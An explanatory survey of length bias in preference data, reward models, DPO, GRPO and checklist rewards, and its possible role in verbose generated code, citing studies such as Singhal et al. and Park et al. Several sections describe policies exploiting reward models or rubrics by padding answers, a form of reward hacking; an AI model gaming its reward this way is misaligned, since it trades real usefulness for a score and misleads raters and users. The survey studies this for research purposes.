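# Length bias in reward models and preference data, and its part in verbose generated code

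## What is length bias, and how does a rating become training?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further on judgements about which of two answers to the same request is better. Those judgements often favour the longer answer. Length bias is the preference for the longer answer that remains when the two are equally good. It is one possible cause of code bloat, meaning lines, comments, helper functions or checks that a programming task does not need.

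Take a small task. A file lists orders, each with a customer and an amount, and the program has to return how much each customer has spent. Eight lines of Python are enough:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict
def totals(path):
    spent = defaultdict(float)
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            spent[row["customer"]] += float(row["amount"])
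    return spent
```

A second solution takes 40 lines. It uses the same loop but adds a description that restates the task, a comment over nearly every statement, a helper function that turns a string into a number, a check that the file exists and an example call at the end. Both programs return the right totals on every test. Which would a rater mark as better?

People could reasonably disagree about which program is better. Someone who skims the two side by side may assume the longer one is more careful, and its check on the file is worth having in some settings. A maintainer may prefer the eight-line version. But if most raters pick the 40-line version, their choice shapes what the model writes for everyone else.

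### From a choice to a score

Training starts with preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person, a model or a test has marked as better. Pairs come from many sources. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three sets: human judgements of answers to open questions, technical answers that StackExchange users had voted up or down, and conversations in which a model wrote the worse answer because it was instructed to be unhelpful.

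Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the mark means only that the chosen answer is better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be correct, or both wrong. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser before training. A rater who slightly preferred the 40-line program therefore leaves the same record as one who found the eight-line program unacceptable.

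Developers next train a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of two points gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the gaps, so the probabilities stay the same. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's.

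That loss does not account for why a rater chose an answer. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be longer than the rejected ones, scoring longer answers higher will reduce the loss, whether or not the raters valued length.

### From a score to a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's score then trains the policy, the language model that will write the answers. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it without limit can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

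total reward = r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The weight β sets how large a gain in score must be to justify a given amount of drift. Singhal and colleagues set it to 0.04 in their standard runs.

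Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the RLHF objective so that an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Training uses the same preference pairs to push the chosen answer's ratio above the rejected answer's, so the policy also learns any length bias in the pairs.

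An AI judge is a language model that developers use to decide which of two answers is better. They can use its verdicts to rank finished models or to create new preference pairs, at much lower cost than with human raters. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt that includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers, which suggests its designers expected length to bias the verdicts.

Best-of-n selection samples n answers to one prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose among candidate programs. Its reward model is about ten times faster than methods that write and run tests, with similar accuracy.

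A verifiable reward comes from a check instead of a learned score. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the solution on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A solution that passes every test earns 1 and any other earns 0, though some developers give partial credit. The 8-line and 40-line solutions would both earn 1, so the reward itself does not favor either. Some training algorithms can still lengthen answers under such a reward.

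Tests can also replace the rater earlier in the process. Zhu and colleagues train their reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, but they count a program as the better of a pair when it passes every test and the other fails at least one. A rater's taste for thorough-looking code therefore can't directly affect the labels. The model could still learn to favor length if the passing programs in the data happened to be longer than the failing ones.

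### When a preference for length is a bias

Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, and Singhal and colleagues note that rewarding length may be legitimate in those cases. A correlation between length and score therefore does not establish a bias by itself.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split judged quality into desirability (whether the answer is correct, consistent and civil), which does not depend on length, and information mass (how much information the answer contains), which tends to grow with length. They had GPT-4 compare variants of its own answers with its ordinary ones. Detailed answers beat ordinary answers, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times over won fewer than half of its comparisons, and so did wordy answers full of broad, unrelated detail.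 A judge that only counted words would have picked the tripled answer. This judge rewarded apparent content, which is a bias only if the reader had no use for that content.

So the definition of length bias has to hold quality fixed. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a paper on automatic scores for translations, defines the bias at length l as the average score of outputs of that length minus their true quality. A positive value means the metric overrates outputs of that length, and a negative value means it underrates them. A reward model that marks down a good answer for being long is therefore biased too.

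Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, turned the idea into a test for reward models. For each school mathematics question, they prepared a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). They then measured how often a reward model scored each correct version above the incorrect answer. The two rates should match. If padding raises the rate, the model rewards length, and if padding lowers it, the model penalises length, as several recent models did. A model may still score long answers higher on average across all prompts, as long as verbosity doesn't raise the score when correctness stays the same.

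*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simpler measure for AI judges. It takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better. This needs no specially written answers, but the two groups contain different questions, so part of the gap may come from one group being harder.

That weakness is an instance of a wider problem, which *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve. Comparing answers that have an attribute with answers that lack it also picks up any other differences between the groups, such as typos or formatting. Asking a language model to rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes is an improvement, but the model tends to correct typos too. *RATE* therefore rewrites each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back,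 and compares the two rewritten versions, since both contain the model's unintended changes. The method assumes that these changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is a strong assumption for length, because it is hard to make an answer longer without adding content, or shorter without losing some.

Tests can show whether two programs are equally correct on the inputs tried, but not whether they are equally good. The file check in the 40-line solution might be clutter in a script run once but an improvement in a program that runs every night. A measured length bias in code is therefore only as reliable as the measure of quality behind it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that suppressing length across the board can remove informative content, since annotators favour the longer answer on some prompts.

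### What a small bias does to training

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats a reward as the sum of two parts, one for quality and one equal to a constant times the length. Suppose the constant is 0.005 points per token (an invented figure), where a token is a word or a piece of one. Two answers are equally good, but one has 200 extra tokens that add nothing useful. Those tokens add 200 × 0.005 = 1 point to its reward, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the padded answer wins 73% of the time. The plain answer would have to be one point better in quality to win half the time.

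A sentence of twenty useless tokens adds only 0.1 points and raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 52%, a change nobody would notice by reading individual verdicts.

Optimization magnifies length bias. Best-of-n selection takes the highest score, so among equally good answers it always returns the longest, however small the reward for length. RLHF pushes in the same direction. Lambert derives the policy that would maximise the total reward exactly. That policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.04, a one-point reward advantage for the padded answer multiplies its odds over the plain one by e^25, or about 72 billion. Real training runs stop well short of that optimum, but a policy trained on a reward model that favours padding 73% of the time may still pad nearly always.

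The example oversimplifies by rewarding every token equally, whereas the judge in Hu and colleagues' experiments gave plain repetition lower scores. Padding has to look like content to raise the score. In a program, a docstring (a written description at the top of a function) or an extra check can look like content, unlike a pasted duplicate.

### Four lengths

So far "length" has meant the length of an answer, but for code it can refer to four things: the whole response the user receives, the code in it, the prose around the code, and the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The prose might include an introduction before the program and an explanation after it. The reasoning sometimes runs to thousands of tokens, and the user may never read it.

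Researchers measure length in different ways. Singhal and colleagues count the tokens in the whole response, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts its characters. Zhu and colleagues extract the code block before scoring, check that it parses, and replace it with an empty string if it does not. Their reward model does not receive the surrounding prose, so it cannot reward a wordy explanation, but it could still reward a long program, including one whose length is mostly comments.

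A change in response length is therefore weak evidence of a change in code length. Suppose a response contains 300 tokens of prose and 100 tokens of code, and a new training method makes responses a quarter shorter. The method may have removed 100 tokens of prose and left the code unchanged, or it may have removed 50 tokens of each. A short response can also contain a bloated program if the model explains nothing.

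Reasoning differs from the other three because its extra length can help a model find a correct program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often makes models reason for longer, and Lambert reports that the extra tokens accompany markedly better performance, whereas in early RLHF answers grew longer for marginal gains in preference. The benefit of longer reasoning does not mean that the program should be longer, or that a method that shortens the reasoning will also shorten the code.

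## Do raters and reward models favour longer answers?

Raters and reward models mostly do favour longer answers. In public preference data, the chosen answer tends to be the longer one, by a modest margin, and the scores of reward models trained on such data often track length much more closely than the raters' choices did. But people's preference for longer answers depends on what the extra words contain. When researchers lengthened answers while trying to keep the content the same, most people picked the shorter version, while reward models still tended to score the longer one higher. These findings come from chat answers, summaries and technical questions, where length means the length of the whole response.

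### How often the longer answer wins

The simplest measure is how often the chosen answer in a pair is the longer one, regardless of quality. Singhal and colleagues found that it was longer in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (their set of human judgements), 59.6% in the StackExchange answers and 63.1% in RLCD (the conversations with deliberately unhelpful answers). No rater chose the answers in RLCD, so its imbalance reflects how a model writes when it is meant to be unhelpful rather than what raters prefer.

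Average lengths show a similar pattern. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted the words in chosen and rejected answers across four large collections.

| Collection | Who chose | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | People | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| RLHFlow mixture | People and models | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 | 175 | 13% |
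| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 typically prefers longer answers more strongly than people do. Some of the 36% in the AlpacaEval row, however, probably reflects the quality of GPT-4's answers rather than their length. AlpacaEval compares answers from 258 models with GPT-4's own, which are long but also better than those of most of the weaker models. UltraFeedback has the smallest gap, which Zhang and colleagues suggest is because its instructions made GPT-4 grade helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, leaving less room for a general impression. Hu and colleagues also found that the chosen answers were generally longer in the 14 preference datasets they examined.

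None of these counts holds quality fixed. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt to do so in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which they used human comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the effect of length on quality, they kept only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but the models still learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered people's preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones by about 5%. People still preferred the larger model's summaries (6.7 billion parameters) about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the model trained on feedback and one trained only to imitate human summaries.

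That third isn't all bias, because a longer summary can include more of the post's important information. Labellers also rated the summaries on separate qualities, and the feedback models improved most on coverage of that information. Stiennon and colleagues point out that how much brevity to give up for coverage is partly an arbitrary decision.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) used people's choices as the standard for judging AI judges. Their data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic built to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 agreed with people often when they had chosen the longer answer and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. The study defined an unbiased judge as one that agrees equally often in both cases. On its scale, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored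 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. People also tended to choose longer answers in this data, so these scores measure only the judge's preference for length beyond theirs.

### Separating style from strength in public votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a single strength β instead of scoring each answer. If users prefer long answers, a wordy model gets a higher β without being more capable.

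LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 analysis by the group behind the site, added the style of the answers to the regression. With length as the only style variable, the formula becomes:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z is the normalised value of (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional to the total length, so 20 extra tokens give a ratio of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the strengths and the coefficient γ together from all the votes, so γ captures the effect that can be attributed to length and the strengths reflect the rest.

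The full regression also included counts of headers, lists and bold text. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has a small advantage on any one vote, winning about 56% of the time when the two models are equally strong. Leaving length out of the regression raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

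Small advantages add up over many votes, and some models moved a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Several models shared sixth place because their votes were too close to rank them separately. Length accounts for most of Grok-2-mini's fall but little of Claude 3 Opus's rise, because controlling for formatting alone would have lifted Opus to eighth. On the site's harder prompts, however, controlling for length alone moved Opus from fourteenth to seventh and Grok-2-mini from fifth to twelfth.

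LMSYS acknowledges that the regression relies on observational votes, and that length can go together with quality in ways that a single strength per model does not capture. When a model reasons through a problem step by step, its answer gets longer and is also more likely to be right. The regression may then attribute a vote to length when the user voted for correctness. The length coefficient therefore measures an association with winning, and only part of that association may be bias.

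More recent votes also favour longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users could also declare a tie, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. These win rates are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform, and when Scale AI controlled for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

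Users there also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with more careful thought. Raters could similarly take length as a sign of effort.

Coding made up 12.4% of the prompts on Scale AI's platform. Neither analysis gives a separate length coefficient for coding, so neither can show whether people who vote on code also favour longer answers.

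### What reward models learn from such data

Singhal and colleagues carried out the founding study of length in RLHF. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF but had mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three datasets, ran RLHF on seven-billion-parameter language models, and compared the answers before and after.

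| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer chosen in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Answer length before and after RLHF (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
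| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the correlations, they sampled eight answers to each prompt, correlated length with reward among the eight, and averaged over prompts. A value of 1 would mean that reward rose in exact proportion to length. In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance (first row), but rewards from the model trained on their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

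A slight preference for longer answers in the data seems to become a strong one in the reward model because the model learns a rule about length from a fairly small set of easy pairs, then applies it everywhere. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, which means the model had barely learned to tell the answers apart. When the model strongly favoured one answer, it was usually the longer one, whether or not people had chosen it. Human preferences about substance are harder to learn, and the WebGPT reward model's accuracy of 61.5% suggests that it had not learned much about them, since always picking the longer answer would have scored 55.7%.

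If RLHF improves answers in ways other than length, answers of the same length should earn more reward after training than before. To test this, the study grouped answers into 20-token length bands, compared the average reward before and after training within each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only about 0.02 within bands, so nearly all the gain came from answers moving into longer bands.

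After training, few WebGPT or StackExchange answers were as short as the originals, so many length bands had little to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, to keep the policy closer to its starting point. The share of the reward gain not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on StackExchange and 19% on RLCD. StackExchange had the highest share, but its answers started close to the maximum length the researchers allowed, so the policy had little room to raise its reward by writing more.

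The most telling experiment replaced the reward model with a reward of 1 − |length/L − 1|, which depends only on an answer's length and peaks at a target of L tokens. The targets were 156 for WebGPT, 250 for StackExchange and 120 for RLCD, so a 78-token WebGPT answer would earn 0.5. A panel of AI judges simulating human annotators then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. Training on length alone did about as well as training on the learned reward in all three settings, as the last two rows of the table show.

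The AI judges' liking for long answers can't fully explain these results. Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the untrained model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained only on length, yet they won only 48% of their comparisons, while the policy's answers won 56%. On RLCD they were also longer and won 52%, compared with the policy's 64%. So training towards a length changed something besides length. They suspect the KL penalty is responsible, because rambling or repetitive text would drift far from the starting model, and the way to write more with the least drift is to be more descriptive. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

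The experiment shows that, for small models in 2023 evaluated by AI judges, a learned reward offered little benefit over a token count. It does not show that the gains from RLHF were worthless.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured the same link on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and found it weaker. The correlation between reward and length was 0.39 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for one built on LLaMA and 0.18 for one built on Alpaca. During RLHF, average answer length rose from 502 to 513 with BLOOMZ, from 468 to 503 with LLaMA and from 513 to 689 with Alpaca, so answers grew most where the correlation was weakest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but enough to show that a correlation measured on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how much a policy's answers will lengthen.

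Shen and colleagues also trained a summarisation policy without the KL penalty that normally restrains it. The average summary length was 220, compared with 51 with the penalty. GPT-4 preferred the restrained policy's summaries by 58% to 42%, so the reward had pushed length well beyond what even an AI judge preferred.

### Do longer answers just contain more information?

Longer answers may score higher because they contain more. Hu and colleagues found that ten widely used reward models all scored GPT-4's detailed answers above its ordinary ones, and its ordinary answers above its concise ones, with averages of 4.09, 3.23 and 1.16 respectively. But a detailed answer differs from a concise one in more than word count, so these averages don't show how much of the difference is due to length alone.

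They split judged quality into desirability and information mass, which makes the defence testable. Quality is the sum of the two, and they estimate information mass by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much information the answer contains given the prompt. If length improves judged quality only by adding information, extra words should stop helping once they add none. The low win rate of answers pasted three times over fits that prediction. A second test fits it too. GPT-4 answered the same questions within set word ranges, then judged the results against its own ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words. Answers of about 146 words won 21% of the time, those of 541 words 63%, and those of 708 words 71%. At 913 words the win rate fell slightly, to 67%.

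Detailed answers have a smaller advantage over concise ones when each is compared with a reference answer of similar length. Hu and colleagues tested this with AdapAlpaca, a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that takes each reference answer from the same word range as the answer being judged. They had 25 people who work with language models judge the pairs. GPT-4's detailed answers won 61.6% of the human comparisons against references of ordinary length and 56.0% against references of matching length. Its concise answers won 10.8% and 29.6%, respectively.

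In both cases, matching the lengths removed roughly half the win rate's distance from an even 50%. That half is best read as an upper limit on what length bias could explain, because matching removes the advantage of wordiness but also the legitimate advantage of an answer with more to offer. The matched references were also written by a model under a word limit, which may have made them worse. The limit applies to one model only. When Llama 3 70B wrote the concise answers, matching lengths raised their human win rate only from 5.7% to 7.2%, and for Qwen1.5 72B the rate fell slightly. Those models were compared with GPT-4, and matching the lengths could not make up for the difference in quality.

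The same benchmark gives a rough idea of how much length inflates reported progress. DPO training raised the win rate of the smallest Tülu 2 model by 4.7 points with ordinary references and by 3.2 points with length-matched ones. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Length therefore explains between a sixth and a third of the improvement, close to what Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries. This is far below the 98% of the reward gain that Singhal and colleagues attributed to length on WebGPT. Their figure is probably higher because they measured the gain with the biased reward model itself, whereas the other two studies used outside judges.

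An answer can also contain more information without being more useful. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt that asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human judge preferred the shorter reference answer. The long answer contained more information, but the question did not call for it. Conditional entropy can't capture that difference because it doesn't measure what the reader wanted.

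*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that if length partly tracks quality in the data, preference labels alone cannot separate a reward for length from a reward for the substance that comes with it, however large the dataset. This is because many different reward functions fit the same set of choices. Separating the two requires changing the length of an answer while keeping the rest the same.

### What happens when only the length changes

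In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, then asked it to make each answer longer without changing anything else. Following the double-rewrite method of *RATE*, they had it shorten each lengthened answer again and paired the two rewrites. Three people and four reward models judged each pair. The reward models were trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference pairs.

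The reward models picked the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time, and people picked it 33.7%. The human figure comes from the 89 pairs left after excluding ties and fully split votes, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The 26.4-point gap between models and people is much larger than that.

This result seems to contradict the votes on Chatbot Arena and Scale AI's platform, where people favoured longer answers. The most likely explanation is that the pairs differ. On a leaderboard, the two answers come from different models, and the longer one may cover things the shorter one leaves out. In the rewritten pairs, the extra words were meant to add nothing, and most people disliked them. The setting also differs, because Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their participants and required a written reason for each choice, which encourages careful reading, whereas leaderboard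 users can vote after skimming both answers.

The rewriting added some information despite the instruction. In the paper's example, a one-line answer on the benefits of exercise becomes a long sentence that also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. If anything, the added detail should have helped the longer version with human raters, so 33.7% may understate people's dislike of pure padding. The reward models' 60.1% may overstate their preference for padding, since part of it may be credit for the added detail, though most readers evidently did not want that detail.

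A surplus of longer winners in the training data does not obviously explain the reward models' preference for longer answers. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training set, the correlation between length and the human label was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where people mostly chose the shorter answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues propose that reward models can amplify faint patterns in their training data, which would fit the idea that the models learn mostly from a few easy pairs. The study's three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also disagreed with people, most of all on length and vagueness.

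*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges and found that most favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When one answer in a pair had been cut short, all five judges chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A judge can evidently favour concise answers and still reject incomplete ones.

Reward models can also favour shorter answers, as several recent ones did when Fein and colleagues tested them with padded mathematics answers. Attempts to remove the original bias may have overcorrected. A correlation of 0.72 from a 2023 reward model is therefore weak evidence about a model in use today. Anyone who blames a reward model for long-winded answers first needs to measure whether that model favours longer or shorter ones.

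## Can training lengthen answers without a biased reward model?

A reward model without length bias would remove one cause of long answers, but at least three others would remain. DPO uses no separate reward model, yet in one set of experiments it doubled the length of answers, even though the chosen answers in the data were barely longer than the rejected ones. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training models to reason, can penalise a wrong answer less when it is long. Rewards based on checklists mostly give credit for including things, which takes more words. Most of the evidence comes from conversation, mathematics and medicine, so applying it to code involves some inference.

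### DPO and the sum over tokens

In DPO, an answer's reward depends on how much likelier training has made it. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm in the reward turns that product into a sum:

implicit reward = β · Σ log(policy's probability of the token / starting model's probability of the token)

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made each token about 2% more likely, so that the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token. An answer of 100 tokens then has an implicit reward of 0.1 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.2, and an answer of 400 tokens has 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 0.6 gives the longer answer a 65% chance of being preferred, although the change per token is the same in both.

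The sum can also favour the shorter answer. With an average log-ratio of −0.02, the longer answer would score −0.8 and the shorter one −0.2. DPO raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's, and a longer answer, whether chosen or rejected, has more tokens that can widen that gap. On this arithmetic alone, DPO should lengthen answers mainly when the chosen answers are longer.

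*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used preference data in which chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in OpenAI's Reddit summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths typical of the data. Smaller values of β, which let the policy drift further from the starting model, gave longer answers.

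In one run on the conversations, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked in the same period. Answers kept getting longer after that, but the win rate did not improve further, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but that length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as a policy in RLHF exploits a reward model. However, part of that correlation is arithmetic. A policy's own answers consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the starting model did, so their log-ratios are positive on average, and longer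 answers add up more of them. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about why answers grew, but this doesn't affect the finding that their length doubled.

Changing the objective gives better evidence that it contributes. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and a modified objective cut output length by 10–40% while improving performance. Other remedies subtract a length term from the objective or, as in SimPO, average log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. Park and colleagues tested only one model size on two datasets, neither about code, so the doubling may not carry over to larger models or to programs.

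### GRPO and the penalty for wrong answers

GRPO usually trains on a verifiable reward, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It samples a group of answers to the same question, checks each one and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (answer's reward − group average) / group's standard deviation

Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If half the answers in the group are right, rewards of 1 and 0 become advantages of +1 and −1. The original algorithm then divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, which spreads the advantage over the whole answer.

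| | Per token, 100-token answer | Per token, 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (+1) | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer (−1) | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Each token of the long wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training favours longer answers among the wrong ones. The division also favours shorter right answers, because each of their tokens receives a larger reward. Both effects can occur even if neither the raters nor the reward model is biased toward length.

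Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, while studying why answers grow during such training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, wrote steadily longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took this as a sign that its reasoning was improving. Liu and colleagues argued that some of the growth could be a side effect of the formula. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by answer length and by the standard deviation.

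The comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on competition mathematics problems. Answers grew under both as the reward rose, so not all of the growth was an artefact. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains had slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy held up.

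Some implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm often used for RLHF, have the same problem as GRPO. Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source implementations, and all five divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. In an RLHF run that used one of them, both the reward model and the loss could therefore have lengthened answers.

Other experiments also suggest that training on wrong answers lengthens outputs. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained on right answers only. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, dividing by the standard deviation made answers lengthen faster and stay longer. Training on the negative updates alone reproduced this pattern, but training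 on the positive updates alone did not. Since Dr. GRPO drops both divisions at once, its main comparison with GRPO can't show how much each contributed.

The effect can also be small. *R²PO* (2026) measured answers to 100 school mathematics questions early and late in GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at about 212. This pattern fits Liu and colleagues' account, but the wrong answers grew by only 5%.

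Removing the division by length may not stop the growth either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, describes a loss computed token by token. If every token has equal weight, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens has ten times the total influence of one with 100. *Ring-Zero* attributes the steady growth of its answers to this extra influence. Answers grew even on easy questions that the model already got right on the first attempt. Raising the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the length of answers for a marginal gain in reward. The model used the extra space, but this comparison doesn't establish that the loss was the reason.

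In these experiments, it is mostly the reasoning that gets longer. An answer to a mathematics problem contains little else, only a short result at the end. In a programming task the response also contains a program. Judging from the formula, if the loss covers the whole response, extra lines in a failing program would dilute the penalty just as extra reasoning does. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a systematic review of 628 studies on improving generated code, Kadam (2026) considers it plausible that the length effects of RLHF and GRPO contribute to verbose code, but notes that neither was studied on code quality directly. Whether longer reasoning leads to longer programs is a separate question.

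### Checklists as rewards

Many requests have no single correct result for a program to check, so some developers use a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for each prompt. A language model grades the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Even if the grader has no bias toward length, this reward can lengthen answers, because meeting a criterion such as "lists at least three symptoms" requires writing them down.

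Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 criteria from rubrics in medicine and science. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require something to be absent, such as errors or invented details, carried 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be bloated or misleading.

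Mahmoud and colleagues used such rubrics to train a seven-billion-parameter model, and its answers to medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. They also compared answers to the same prompt at eight points in training. Longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.525), but length had almost no correlation with meeting absence criteria.

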